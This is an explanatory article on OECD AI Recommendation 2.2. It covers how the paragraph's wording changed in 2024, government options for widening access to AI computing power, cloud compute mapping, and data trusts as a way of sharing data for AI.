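# OECD AI Recommendation 2.2: fostering an inclusive AI-enabling ecosystem

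## What Recommendation 2.2 says and how its wording changed in 2024

Recommendation 2.2 asks governments to foster a digital ecosystem for trustworthy artificial intelligence (AI), and access to it. The ecosystem includes data, AI technologies, computing and connectivity infrastructure, and ways of sharing knowledge about AI. Its last sentence invites governments to consider promoting mechanisms for sharing data, such as data trusts, in which an independent steward manages data for others. Recommendation 2.2 is part of the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) ("the Recommendation"), the first intergovernmental standard on AI.

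### Legal status and adherents

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), established in 1961, has 38 member countries, most of them wealthy democracies, which use it to compare policies and agree on standards. Its governing Council can adopt Decisions, which bind every member that does not abstain, and Recommendations, which are not legally binding. Governments are therefore not legally required to follow Recommendation 2.2, but the OECD describes a Recommendation as a political commitment and expects the governments behind it to "do their best to implement" it. The OECD's Digital Policy Committee must report to the Council on implementation by May 2029 and at least every ten years after that.

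Adhering to the Recommendation still matters for countries that want to join the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), an international body that the OECD hosts. The OECD's terms for new members include accepting its substantive legal instruments in force, even non-binding ones. Countries that want to join GPAI must show commitment to the Recommendation's values by adhering to it, according to Middle East AI News' *Saudi Arabia becomes member of OECD-hosted GPAI*. These requirements give countries a reason to adhere to the whole text, but a weaker reason to act on any one paragraph.

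Governments that have signed up to the Recommendation are called "Adherents". AIhub's *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) reported the initial 42: the 36 OECD members at the time plus Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania. Colombia and Costa Rica later became members. Egypt, Malta, Singapore and Ukraine also adhered, bringing the total to 46 by December 2023, according to the OECD's (2024) report to its Council on the Recommendation's first five years.

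The current number is slightly uncertain. The OECD's overview page gives 47, which matches the 46 countries plus the European Union. But Saudi Arabia adhered in June 2025, and Saudi Gazette's *In a boost with global standard, Saudi Arabia joins OECD Recommendation* (2025) put the number of adherents from outside the OECD's membership at ten. The eight earlier non-members, the EU and Saudi Arabia make ten, so the likeliest total is 48. (If the newspaper's ten are all states, as it wrote, the total with the EU is 49.)

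The text these governments adhered to has two parts. The first has five principles for everyone with a stake in AI: inclusive growth and well-being; human rights and democratic values; transparency; robustness, security and safety; and accountability. The second has five recommendations to governments alone, covering research investment, the AI ecosystem, the policy environment, skills and the labour market, and international co-operation. Recommendation 2.2 is the second of these five. The OECD often calls all ten "the OECD AI Principles", so some of its pages refer to "Principle 2.2".

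### The two texts side by side

The Council has revised the Recommendation twice. In November 2023 it changed only the definition of an AI system, so the OECD (2023) text from that month still has the 2019 wording of Recommendation 2.2. The OECD's *Revised Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) rewrote Recommendation 2.2 on 3 May 2024.

| Part of the paragraph | 2019 | 2024 |
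| --- | --- | --- |
| Title | "Fostering a digital ecosystem for AI" | "Fostering an inclusive AI-enabling ecosystem" |
| What governments should foster | "a digital ecosystem" | "an inclusive, dynamic, sustainable, and interoperable digital ecosystem" |
| Words that open the list | "in particular" | "inter alia" |
| Technology and infrastructure | "digital technologies and infrastructure" | "data, AI technologies, computational and connectivity infrastructure" |
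| Sharing of AI knowledge | "mechanisms for sharing AI knowledge, as appropriate" | unchanged |
| Sharing of data | "mechanisms, such as data trusts" | unchanged |

The OECD's report to the Council, dated nine days before the revision, explains most of these changes. It says the old title did not make clear that the ecosystem exists to enable AI and did not mention inclusion, which the report describes as access to AI resources "for a diverse set of users". Of the four new adjectives, only "inclusive" also appears in the new title.

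The report also defines the other adjectives. A dynamic ecosystem responds quickly to changing technology. A sustainable one prioritises long-term social, environmental and economic well-being, including by limiting its carbon footprint and resource use. An interoperable one lets AI systems work together across domains. The Recommendation itself defines none of the four adjectives. These qualities can also conflict. A new data centre may widen access to computing while raising electricity use, and the Recommendation sets no priorities for such cases. The report advises only that policies on computing capacity should take environmental effects into account.

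The report called for the list to be clearer about which elements governments should address. The 2019 phrase "digital technologies and infrastructure" could cover nearly any electronic device or system. The new list names computing, which the report's discussion of Recommendation 2.2 explains by pointing to the growing importance of computational power for developing and adopting AI. The 2024 list also adds data as a component of the ecosystem in its own right. In 2019, data came into the paragraph only through the sentence on data sharing and the definition of AI knowledge.

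"AI technologies" is on its face narrower than "digital technologies", but the difference seems to matter little. The OECD's explanatory page for the paragraph, *Fostering an including [sic] AI-enabling ecosystem (Principle 2.2)*, still lists affordable broadband, data storage and the Internet of Things (networked sensors and devices) among the technologies that governments should help to provide.

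The change from "in particular" to "inter alia" (Latin for "among other things") is harder to explain. The report uses the new phrase in its assessment of the paragraph without arguing for it, and it may be no more than a drafter's habit. Both phrases leave the list open, but "inter alia" presents the listed items as examples rather than as the ones that matter most. The 2024 text is more specific than its predecessor about what belongs in the ecosystem, but it gives those items slightly less priority.

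### How much the paragraph asks

The strongest words in the paragraph are "should foster". In a non-binding text, "should" creates no obligation, but it does set an expectation of action, and a government that did nothing about data, computing or connectivity would fall short of it. The expectation covers both the development of the ecosystem and access to it. A state that paid for a supercomputer and reserved it for one ministry would have done something for development but very little for access.

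The OECD explains that governments work towards "providing, or promoting the provision of" what AI needs, together with the private sector where appropriate. Recommendation 2.2 does not oblige them to own or run the infrastructure. Either a public computing centre or vouchers for commercial cloud services would fit.

The wording on data sharing is much weaker, because governments "should consider promoting" mechanisms for it. A government could study such mechanisms, decide that its existing law is enough, and still have complied. The wording on data trusts is weaker still, because they are only an example, introduced by "such as". No adherent has to set one up or even favour the model over others, and the explanatory page gives "trusted third parties" as an alternative. Whatever mechanism a government promotes should, however, support sharing that is "safe, fair, legal and ethical". The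 risks the OECD lists include breaches of privacy and confidentiality, harm to intellectual property and competition, and threats to national security.

Three other phrases affect how strong the duty is. One of them, "as appropriate", comes at the end of the list, right after the sharing of AI knowledge. Grammatically, it could qualify only that item or the whole list. The narrower reading is more natural, because some AI knowledge is proprietary or dangerous and a call to share all of it would make little sense. On either reading, the government decides what is appropriate.

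The phrase "for trustworthy AI" limits the kind of ecosystem that governments should foster. The Recommendation does not define trustworthy AI separately, so the meaning has to come from the five principles in its first half. The introduction to the recommendations for governments also says that governments should implement them consistently with those principles. A subsidy for computing power therefore does not fully meet Recommendation 2.2 if the government ignores whether the resulting systems are safe or respect privacy. Recommendation 2.2 does not specify how much attention to these issues would be enough.

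The same introductory instruction, which applies to all five recommendations, includes a call for "special attention to small and medium-sized enterprises". It is easy to miss because it is outside the text of Recommendation 2.2. For Recommendation 2.2, the OECD interprets it as helping smaller firms get data, AI technologies, connectivity, computing capacity and cloud platforms, to support competition and innovation. There is no target, such as a share of public computing time for small firms.

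### What counts as AI knowledge

The Recommendation defines five terms, including "AI knowledge" but not "ecosystem" or "data trust". AI knowledge means the skills and resources that someone needs to "understand and participate in the AI system lifecycle, including managing risks". The definition's examples are data, code, algorithms, models, research, know-how, training programmes, governance, processes and best practices. The lifecycle runs from planning and data collection through building, testing and deployment to retirement.

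The term "AI knowledge" is much broader than knowledge in the everyday sense and includes datasets, published models and courses for civil servants. The examples don't include hardware, which is why computing is listed separately. Data now appears both as a component of the ecosystem and within AI knowledge. The words about managing risks date from 2024. The OECD's report had recommended them on the ground that taking part in the AI lifecycle includes knowing how to manage its risks.

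### Where Recommendations 2.1 and 2.3 begin

Recommendation 2.2 concerns the inputs that developers and users of AI need, and whether they can get them. Under Recommendation 2.1, governments should consider long-term public investment in AI research and development and in open datasets. The 2024 revision added open science and open-source tools, both of which the OECD's report called critical to AI's development so far. Under Recommendation 2.3, governments should try out controlled test environments, adapt their regulation to encourage innovation and competition, and promote a policy environment that helps AI systems move from the laboratory into use.

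Recommendations 2.1 and 2.2 overlap. The National AI Research Resource in the United States is a scheme to give researchers shared computing power, data and other tools. The OECD's report puts it under 2.1, where it belongs as public spending on research, and lists a proposed budget of 2.6 billion dollars for 2023 to 2029. But the scheme is also close to a model case of 2.2, because it gets computing power to people who lack it. The report also lists the United States under 2.2, among the adherents with policies to improve access to computing for researchers and start-ups. Open government data also appears under both, with national data portals under 2.1 and platforms for sharing open government data under 2.2.

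A workable test is to ask what the policy changes. If it changes how much research takes place, it falls mainly under 2.1; if it changes who can get data or computing, under 2.2; if it changes what the law permits or requires, under 2.3. By this test, the investments in cloud competitiveness that the report records for Korea and the European Union belong under 2.2, where the report puts them, and a competition rule for cloud providers would belong under 2.3. Some policies will still fit under two headings, and the revision probably made this more common by adding open-source tools to 2.1 and data to 2.2. The overlap is harmless for a government choosing policies, but it makes policies harder to count because the same programme can appear under either heading or both.

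### Is the text too vague to guide anyone?

A critic could object that wording this broad excludes almost nothing. Rural broadband, a chip factory, a health data platform and a national strategy document can all pass as fostering a digital ecosystem. The paragraph sets no quantity, deadline or minimum level of access, and the 2024 revision made the list even more open-ended by adding "inter alia". The OECD's own practice supports the objection, since the initiatives it has counted under Recommendation 2.2 include whole national AI strategies, technology roadmaps and AI measures in response to COVID-19. If nearly any digital policy counts, the existence of such a policy is weak evidence that the Recommendation guided it.

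The OECD replies that the breadth is deliberate. The background note to the Recommendation describes the aim as a standard "flexible enough to stand the test of time", and the OECD's *Evolving with innovation*, a commentary on the 2024 update, argues that governments can adapt non-binding principles to their own conditions at a manageable pace. This argument has some merit, because the adherents range from the United States to Peru and Egypt, and a computing target that made sense for one would be absurd for another. The 2019 paragraph also remained valid after generative AI arrived. The 2024 revision clarified it but kept its basic request, which would hardly have been possible if the drafters had named a type of chip or a size of computer.

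But the reply explains only why the text has no common numbers, not why it has no common procedure, which could fit very different countries. The OECD's report recommended such a procedure: governments should assess their national computing capacity and needs, and could then use the results to draw up a plan for AI computing. Peru could do this as well as the United States could, with different results. The revised paragraph mentions neither an assessment nor a plan.

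The objection is also slightly overstated. The paragraph does rule out some things, mostly omissions, such as building capacity that outsiders cannot use or promoting data sharing with no regard for privacy. But it gives no way to tell a serious effort from a token one, which the OECD has left to guidance outside the text. *From dialogue to delivery*, a November 2026 OECD article by four contributors about workshops with Southeast Asian governments, says the real challenge is "no longer defining principles but making them work in practice". It points to the OECD's AI Policy Toolkit, which helps governments map their existing policies and set priorities. The toolkit is voluntary, as is Recommendation 2.2.

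## Access to computing power

The 2024 revision added computational infrastructure to Recommendation 2.2. The fullest guidance on it is the OECD's *A blueprint for building national compute capacity for artificial intelligence* (2023), which an expert group helped to prepare. The blueprint defines AI compute as "stacks" (layers) of hardware and software that run specialised AI work efficiently. The hardware includes memory, storage, networking and chips, especially graphics processing units (GPUs), which carry out many calculations at once.

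AI developers use computing power mainly for training and inference. Training sets a model's internal values by running data through it many times, and inference is the use of the finished model. One training run needs far more computing than one inference, but people use a successful model so often that inference usually needs more in total over the model's life. Developers can train a model on another continent with little loss, but inference for a voice assistant works badly if the server is far from the user.

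Three kinds of provider run large-scale AI compute. Governments fund supercomputing centres, mostly for academic and military users. Companies such as Meta own private clusters, which they use themselves or rent to other firms. Public cloud providers, led by Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud, rent out computing on demand. They are "public" in the sense of "public house", meaning open to any customer (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2024, *Compute North vs. Compute South*). The categories overlap because companies sometimes open ageing private clusters to customers, and many government schemes run on the big cloud firms' machines.

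### Capacity and access

Compute access is the practical ability of a given user to obtain AI compute, and a country's stock of machines is a poor guide to it. In a hypothetical example, a start-up rents GPUs in a foreign data centre because its own country has none. Another country has a powerful national supercomputer, but the rules admit only university researchers. The first start-up has better compute access than start-ups in the second country, even though the second country has more capacity.

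Access to computing power depends on price, usage rights and skills as well as on machines. In a 2022 survey for the blueprint, 52% of respondents had difficulty getting enough AI compute. Asked about the main barrier, 44% named cost, 20% expertise and 13% availability. The survey had 118 complete responses from people chosen for their knowledge of the subject, so the percentages aren't representative of any country. They suggest, however, that a new data centre could fail to improve access for many users.

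Recommendation 2.2 is about what governments do. If the first government has done nothing, its start-up got access to computing power through the market alone, and the second government better satisfies the Recommendation because it at least built something that researchers can use. But even a modest effort by the first government, such as a grant towards cloud bills or a negotiated discount, would reverse this. Either would count as fostering access, and nothing in the text requires the chips to be inside the country. The second government is also shutting out the small firms to which the Recommendation gives special attention, though it could fix much of this by reserving some of the machine's hours for them.

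The first country's position is more fragile, however. A foreign supplier or government could cut the start-up off.

### The 2023 blueprint for national compute plans

The blueprint starts from three questions: how much AI compute a country has, how much it needs, and how it compares with other countries. It then groups more detailed questions under three dimensions.

| Dimension | What it covers | Examples of questions for a government |
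| --- | --- | --- |
| Capacity | Supply and demand, now and in future | How much of the existing supply is actually available? Do rented servers abroad count? Which sectors need more? |
| Effectiveness | People, policy, innovation, access | Are there enough skilled staff? Do cost or usage rights keep some groups out? |
| Resilience | Security, sovereignty, sustainability | Which laws govern the machines? Could supply survive a global shock? Can the electricity grid cope? |

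How a government should expand access to computing power depends on its goals. "Scaling up" means paying for a few large systems that can train the most complex models, while "scaling out" means paying for many smaller ones for students, researchers and ordinary firms. The OECD cites Thailand and Indonesia, where government support has put small clusters in several universities, and adds that even a subsidised data-science laptop can widen access. Recommendation 2.2 allows either strategy, though the word "inclusive" fits scaling out better.

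The blueprint gives governments questions to work through but no weights or thresholds for assessing the answers, and its expert group could not find a single unit that captures all AI compute. A government could work through every question and still not know whether it had enough. But the exercise would make it consider demand, which is easy to neglect because a new supercomputer is a more visible achievement.

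The OECD wrote in 2023 that no country had sufficient data on its AI compute or a targeted plan for it, but the part about plans is now out of date. The European Commission aims to triple the EU's data centre capacity by 2033, according to the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, counts 185 government-backed "sovereign AI" projects worldwide in *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, last updated in August 2026. Of these, 59% are infrastructure projects, and governments announced more of those in the first quarter of 2026 than in all of 2024.

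The OECD had in mind plans that begin with an assessment of need, and a project or a target is still not a plan of that kind. The EU's target covers data centres in general, but the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung stresses that large AI models require fundamentally different infrastructure from conventional cloud computing. Investment is also very unevenly spread, with CNAS attributing nearly two-thirds of the disclosed total to Japan and the United Arab Emirates. The Emirates have not adhered to the Recommendation, so governments evidently have strong reasons of their own to build.

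### How the OECD maps public cloud compute

The gap in data has been harder to close. The OECD began by measuring the public cloud, because many kinds of user can access it and its providers publish what they offer. Lehdonvirta, Wu and colleagues set out the method for the OECD in *Measuring domestic public cloud compute availability for artificial intelligence* (2025). They count cloud regions, the geographic areas in which a provider groups its data centres, and record which AI chips customers can rent in each.

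*The geography of AI compute*, an OECD post from October 2025, reports a 2023 pilot of this method. The researchers found 187 cloud regions run by six providers in 39 economies. Thirteen OECD countries hosted chips suitable for training advanced models, and four more (Chile, Mexico, Switzerland and Turkey) hosted chips suitable only for deployment. The other 21 of the OECD's 38 members had no public cloud AI compute. Five of those 21, including Norway and Spain, had cloud regions, but none with the GPUs counted.

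Finland was another of the five. Its one cloud region had no relevant GPUs, so the country fell into what Lehdonvirta and colleagues call the "Compute Desert". The method missed LUMI, a European public supercomputer in Finland with 11,912 GPUs. The pilot also left out chips that cloud firms design for themselves, such as Google's tensor processing units.

Few of the places that had GPUs had the best chips. The Nvidia H100, then the most powerful chip for training, was available in nine regions worldwide, eight in the United States and one in the Netherlands. According to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* from the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, more than 150 countries have no AI computing hub.

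The OECD has since automated data collection and moved to a smaller unit, the availability zone, which consists of one or more data centres within a region. It assigns each zone to a tier based on the best chip available there.

| Tier | What the chips can do | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Training, fine-tuning (adapting an existing model) and inference | Nvidia A100, H100 and B300 |
| 2 | Fine-tuning and inference | Nvidia V100 and L4 |
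| 3 | Inference only | Nvidia T4, AWS Inferentia |
| 4 | No AI work | Nvidia Tesla M60 |

Zones without any GPU form a fifth group. The OECD then calculates the share of each country's zones in each tier. These shares are easy to misinterpret. For example, a hypothetical Country A with one of its two zones in Tier 1 has a share of 50%, while Country B, with ten of its 40 zones in Tier 1, has a share of only 25% despite having ten times as many Tier 1 zones. If a provider opened a third zone in Country A for ordinary web hosting, the country's share would fall to 33%, even though it would have lost no chips.

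Neither figure measures how many chips exist. Country A's one good zone might hold a few dozen or many thousands, and providers keep the numbers secret. Lehdonvirta and colleagues interviewed ten experts, three of them from large cloud companies, and none would or could supply any numbers. Tier 1 is also very broad. It includes both zones that offer the A100, which dates from 2020, and zones that offer Nvidia's far newer B300.

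Comparisons with the pilot are risky as well. The unit has changed and the list of chips is longer. The number of providers covered has risen from six to seven, with Baidu and the Swiss firm Exoscale added and Huawei dropped for now. Oracle is still missing, so the method would overlook the more than 4,000 Nvidia chips that CNAS lists in an Oracle region in Abu Dhabi.

These data show fairly well in which countries a customer of a major cloud provider can rent a given type of chip. They lack the quantities needed to measure capacity and the prices and waiting times needed to measure access. Neither a start-up that rents computing power abroad nor a supercomputer closed to outside users would affect its country's score.

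### Build, subsidise, rent abroad or open the market

Governments have four main ways to widen access to computing power. The first two are running their own supercomputers and paying for vouchers that users spend with private cloud firms. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, groups these two under "public compute", meaning the use of government funds to give particular groups access to computing.

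A public facility gives the government the most control over who can use it. The government can reserve time for researchers and small firms that could never outbid a large company. The OECD's *Competition in artificial intelligence infrastructure* (2025) lists public compute as a policy that competition authorities might support, since it can help smaller developers overcome economies of scale. But GPU clusters are expensive and must be used heavily to repay the investment. Lehdonvirta and colleagues doubted that most governments were spending enough to challenge the large cloud firms, though they regarded LUMI as a possible exception.

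Vouchers directly address cost, the barrier that respondents to the OECD's survey named most often. They are quick to introduce, and a government can stop them if demand is low. But the money goes to companies that already dominate the market. Demand for AI infrastructure also often exceeds supply, and where chips are scarce, subsidised users may bid against one another, so that part of the subsidy is lost to higher prices.

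The third option is to secure capacity abroad, through a contract or a shared regional facility such as LUMI, a joint European project. The University of Cape Town is building a smaller shared facility, which according to CNAS is meant to serve 300 users at five or more African institutions by its third year. The World Economic Forum (2026) criticises how often governments' ambitions in this area are reduced to a race to build large domestic data centres. Sharing is an alternative, but it creates a new form of dependence unless the partners trust the legal and technical guarantees.

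Competition policy, the fourth option, belongs mainly under Recommendation 2.3, but it affects the price of the other three. Three companies had 74% of the global cloud market in 2023 and Nvidia had 90% of the GPU market, according to figures cited in the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026). Many large firms also sell cloud services while developing models that compete with those of their customers. The OECD advises authorities to examine acquisitions and partnerships that could lock users in.

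One counterargument is that concentration in chips and cloud services has not stopped competition in AI models. The number of language model developers rose from 9 in January 2024 to 47 in April 2026, and the OECD's quality-adjusted price index for these models fell by nearly 80%. Access has therefore improved a great deal for the many firms that want a good model but don't want to rent chips. The argument is stronger for using AI than for building it, because a developer who needs to train a model on confidential medical records still has to find GPUs. Cheaper models also may not lower users' bills, because AI agents use far more computing power per task than chatbots do.

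Competition policy is slow, and a three-year investigation won't help a start-up that needs computing power now. Vouchers for computing time seem the best first step where cost is the main obstacle and demand is uncertain. A public computing facility makes more sense where many users have steady needs, or where data cannot leave the country.

### Sovereignty, energy and misuse

The case for domestic capacity is partly legal. A state can enforce its rules most easily on machines in its own territory, and it may distrust the states where its suppliers are based. The US CLOUD Act of 2018, for example, lets American law enforcement agencies demand data from American companies even when the data is stored in another country.

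CNAS replies that a national data centre only moves the dependence to another layer. More than three-fifths of the projects it tracks have a disclosed foreign partner, usually American, and Nvidia supplies the GPUs for 45% of the infrastructure projects. This is true, but some layers are riskier than others. A foreign cloud firm can close an account in a day, whereas chips a country already owns normally keep working for years after their maker stops selling to it. Domestic capacity therefore helps protect a country against suddenly losing access, but much less against falling behind as its chips age.

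Energy use conflicts more directly with the call for a "sustainable" ecosystem. By the OECD's comparison, one megawatt of continuous power matches the yearly electricity use of about 800 American homes, so a 100-megawatt data centre uses as much electricity as about 80,000 homes. Defenders of new capacity point to renewable power, more efficient chips and the reuse of models that others have already trained. These measures reduce the energy needed for each task, but total use can still rise if demand grows faster. Renting computing power abroad only moves the demand to another country's grid. The conflict is greatest when a government builds new machines without knowing who will use them, and least when it opens existing machines to more users.

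Wider access could also help people misuse AI, for instance for fraud or cyberattacks. Governments cannot ignore this risk, because the recommendation calls for an ecosystem "for trustworthy AI". One reply is that shared computing is easier to supervise than privately owned chips. A cloud provider can check who its customers are and can often tell from technical records, without reading customers' data, whether a job is large-scale training. Lehdonvirta and colleagues describe how a state could require checks on algorithms and data before a training run begins.

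Such checks work best for very large runs. Adapting a freely available model takes a small fraction of that computing power, and a harmful job of that size is hard to tell from a harmless one. Restricting everyone's access would hurt students and small firms most, while well-funded criminals could rent computing power elsewhere. Identity checks and conditions of use for subsidised computing are more proportionate and fit the Recommendation better than either open access or no access.

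### Users in other countries and chip export controls

Recommendation 2.2 does not state whose access governments should foster. The more natural reading is domestic, because each government is to foster an ecosystem and the OECD's guidance on compute concerns national needs and plans. Recommendation 2.5 covers international co-operation separately and encourages governments to share AI knowledge rather than hardware. One could still argue that "inclusive" extends beyond national borders, and that a government which hosts much of the world's AI compute should care about users in countries with none. Adherents can refuse foreign researchers access to their supercomputers without departing from the text, though granting it would be in the spirit of the text.

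Export controls on chips are therefore compatible with Recommendation 2.2. The main example is the United States' ban on selling its most advanced AI chips to China, which has not adhered to the Recommendation. The controls visibly affected the public cloud. In the 2023 census, no region in China offered the H100, or the H800 and A800 that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier rules. The controls may have affected private clusters less. An expert interviewed by Lehdonvirta and colleagues thought any smuggled chips would go to these clusters, out of sight.

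An export control that cut off another adherent would be harder to reconcile with the Recommendation. It would not breach any specific wording, but one government would be obstructing what it had encouraged the other to do. Countries that import their computing power are vulnerable to such controls. The OECD lists them among the risks of relying on foreign AI services, along with higher prices and interruptions. A start-up that rents chips abroad has access only while both its own government and its supplier's allow it.

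## Data trusts and other ways of sharing data and AI knowledge

A start-up with enough computing power still needs data, but hospitals, companies and public bodies hold much of the most useful data and often don't want to share it. *Enabling data sharing for social benefit through data trusts* (Aapti Institute and Open Data Institute, 2021) describes how organisations "hoard" data because they misjudge its value or the risk of sharing it, and how members of the public withhold theirs because nobody has addressed their concerns about harm.

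England's health service ran into the second problem in May 2021. It planned to collect patient records from general practitioners, with names replaced by codes, and to treat patients as consenting unless they opted out. *Unlocking the promise of UK health data* (Redhead, Bowden and colleagues, 2024) recounts that more than a million people opted out within a month and the service paused the plan. Patients interviewed for the paper were mostly happy to support research, but they distrusted private companies and wanted a say in who used their records.

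Advocates of data trusts want an independent steward to stand between the people who supply data and those who want to use it, but they have never fully agreed on what makes such a steward trustworthy.

### How the idea developed

The legal scholar Lilian Edwards suggested in 2004 that the law could treat companies that collect personal data as its trustees. In 2016 the computer scientist Neil Lawrence proposed data trusts that people would set up for themselves. Wendy Hall and Jérôme Pesenti then used the term more loosely in their review of the UK's AI industry. In *Recommendations of the review* (2017) they called for data trusts as "proven and trusted frameworks and agreements" between organisations that hold data and organisations that want it for AI.

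The Open Data Institute (ODI), a British non-profit, defined a data trust in 2018 as "a legal structure that provides independent stewardship of data". It ran three pilots with government funding between December 2018 and March 2019. The OECD adopted its Recommendation in May 2019, about a month after the ODI published the results, so data trusts were almost untested when they entered the text.

Later that year Lawrence and the legal scholar Sylvie Delacroix set out the most demanding version in *Bottom-up data Trusts* (2019). People would pool their rights under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), such as the rights to obtain, move and erase their data. A trustee would exercise these rights for the whole group. There would be many trusts with different aims, and people could switch between them.

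### Does a steward need a trustee's duties?

Delacroix and Lawrence base their case for data trusts on the trustee's fiduciary duty, which requires undivided loyalty to the beneficiaries. Someone with an ordinary duty of care is liable only for failing to take reasonable care against foreseeable harm. Trustees may draw a salary but may not profit from the trust, and if a beneficiary sues, they have to prove that they acted properly. Delacroix and Lawrence reject Edwards's version, along with a later proposal by the American scholar Jack Balkin to make online companies "information fiduciaries", because a company cannot be wholly loyal to its users while it earns money for shareholders from their data.

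The ODI moved towards this view. In *Data trusts in 2020*, Hardinges added "fiduciary" to the ODI's definition. The remaining dispute was over legal form. The ODI's lawyers had advised that data is not property, so nobody can hold it in a legal trust. Delacroix and Lawrence answered that a trust can hold rights. Trustees routinely hold bank accounts, for example, which are only claims against the bank. This is a convincing answer to the property objection, but they conceded that the GDPR did not then let people hand over the relevant rights to a third party, so their model needed a change in the law.

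The Open Data Institute prefers not to wait for a formal trust, because a company or charity can also require its stewards to be loyal. The National Trust, for example, which looks after much of Britain's countryside, began in 1894 as a non-profit company. The institute's position seems better for a government that wants something working soon. The duty of loyalty protects people, so a charity with strict duties would protect them better than a formal trust with vague terms.

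Recommendation 2.2 does not define "data trusts", so the term could have either Hall and Pesenti's meaning or Delacroix and Lawrence's. A government that published model data-sharing contracts would be promoting data trusts only in the first sense.

### An example with patient records

Suppose 50,000 patients want an AI company to build a tool that detects kidney disease early, but don't want to give the company their records. The patients could use a structure that Redhead and colleagues propose for English GP data, the charitable incorporated organisation. This legal form can sign contracts and answers to a single regulator, the Charity Commission.

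The patients contribute by giving consent, perhaps with limits such as barring access by insurers. Their records can stay with the GP practices, which remain legally responsible for them. The trust therefore needs many practices to co-operate, and some may refuse.

The charity's trustees decide on the company's application for access. Patients in the study wanted most of the board to be people like themselves, but accepted that it would need clinical and technical expertise. In this example, the trustees let the company train one named tool on coded records inside a secure computing system. The company pays a fee and receives the trained model but no copy of the records.

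A patient who later withdraws can stop future use of their record. If the company held a copy, the trust could ask for its erasure, but the GDPR right to erasure has exceptions, including for some overriding legitimate interests. Deleting a record also does not undo its effect on the finished model. If the company breaks the terms, for instance by selling the tool to an insurer, the trust can cut off access and sue for breach of contract. If the trustees misbehave, the Charity Commission can step in.

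Trustees' duties to patients depend on the kind of trust. In Delacroix and Lawrence's model, trustees owe loyalty to the people who contributed. Trustees of a charity have to further its purposes, and the beneficiaries here would be the public at large. If a drug company offered a deal that would help millions but that most contributors disliked, trustees in Delacroix and Lawrence's model would have to put the contributors first, while charity trustees might feel bound to accept. Redhead and colleagues reduce the conflict with a draft purpose clause that refers to promoting research "on terms acceptable to patients".

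### How data trusts differ from the alternatives

| Arrangement | Who decides on access | What the decision-maker owes the people behind the data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Open data | The publisher, once; then anyone may reuse it | Compliance with the law before release |
| Bilateral contract | The data holder | Whatever the law and its own promises require |
| Trusted third party | Usually the holders; the third party carries out an agreed task, such as linking records | Performance of the agreed task |
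| Data cooperative | The members or the managers they elect | Duties run mainly to the cooperative |
| Data space | Each participating organisation, under common rules | Compliance with the law and the common rules |
| Data trust | An independent steward | Loyalty to the beneficiaries or to the trust's purpose |

These are typical cases, and real schemes often mix them. Delacroix and Lawrence allow for trusts that consult their members so closely that they work much like cooperatives. Labels are also unreliable. Hardinges describes "data trusts" from the company BrightHive in which each member keeps control of its own data, so they are closer to data spaces.

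A bilateral contract is usually enough when one hospital deals with one developer and patients have no objection. A trust is more useful when there are many contributors with conflicting interests. In the ODI's wildlife pilot, for example, academics had collected data for research, and app developers wanted to use it to build tools against illegal trade.

### What pilots and working trusts have shown

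The ODI's other two pilots dealt with food waste and with public services in Greenwich, London, where the data covered car charging, parking and heating in social housing. All three were studies of whether a trust could work. The ODI found strong demand and concluded that existing legal structures were sufficient, but it was still seeking funding to continue pilots such as the wildlife one. The Food Standards Agency's *Food Data Trust* (2021) also covers only the design stage. It proposes the legal form, contracts and winding-up arrangements for a food data trust.

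For a 2021 report commissioned by GPAI, the Aapti Institute and Open Data Institute surveyed 45 people who ran data trusts or similar projects or worked on related topics. The projects performed many of a trust's functions, but performing all of them "remains a challenge". Interest was concentrated in Europe and North America, so data trusts are an odd example for a Recommendation whose adherents include Peru and Egypt.

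Three more British pilots came from the Data Trusts Initiative, based at Cambridge. Gardner (2022) announced the first two, one for residents of the fishing town of Brixham and one for health research on pregnancy and childhood in Scotland. The third was the GP study by Redhead and colleagues. They surveyed 184 patients and 86 GPs and held interviews and focus groups, but did not aim to set up a working trust. Many focus-group members had health-care experience, so their support for the idea may not be typical.

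*My Voice, Your Voice, Our Voice* (Ding, Jäger et al., 2024) describes how 15 British choirs recorded songs to train an AI model, which artists then used in an exhibition at the Serpentine gallery in London. Only 4% of the singers who answered a survey were uncomfortable with the artists training a model on their voices, but over 25% objected to outsiders doing so. A single yes-or-no consent form would not have recorded this difference. The data steward's independence was doubtful, however, because its legal entity belonged to the Serpentine, which had commissioned the exhibition.

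UK Biobank, a charitable company set up in 2006, is the strongest candidate for a data trust that works at scale. It holds genetic data and samples from about half a million people, and researchers have trained medical AI models on its data. Hardinges counts it as a possible data trust because its directors also act as charity trustees. It would not meet Delacroix and Lawrence's narrower definition, because participants don't pool their legal rights. A data trust has therefore supplied AI training data at scale under the broader definition, but under the narrower one, the largest dataset produced by the pilots described here was a choir dataset.

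### Objections and replies

The most practical objection to data trusts is their cost. A trust needs lawyers, secure systems and staff, and Pinsent Masons, a law firm, asks who will pay for them in the long run if the trust is not allowed to make a profit. Hardinges replies that organisations which benefit from the sharing may fund some trusts, and that other trusts can charge for access. He also warns trusts against selling analysis of their own data, because they would then compete with their users. Public funding is the obvious answer for health data, though it makes the trust less independent of the government.

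Incentives are a bigger problem. A company whose data gives it an advantage has little reason to hand control to someone else, and Hardinges admits that much of the demand for trusts has come from high-level policy proposals. Some writers would therefore make trusts compulsory. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) proposes a public trust that would control access to AI training data, including text from the open web, and negotiate terms for the public. Such a trust would have bargaining power only if the law stopped developers from collecting the same text themselves. Patients have more bargaining power because their records are not on the web, and the mass opt-out of 2021 halted a government programme even though no trust was involved.

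Letting people choose also reduces data quality. Opt-out rates in England differ by region and demographic group, and *NHS national data opt-outs* warns that researchers cannot correct for the effects with the data they have. Competing trusts could split the population further, whereas the OECD wants governments to promote datasets that are as representative as possible. Defenders of trusts can reply that distrust already makes people opt out and that a trust might bring some of them back, though nobody has yet tested this on a large scale.

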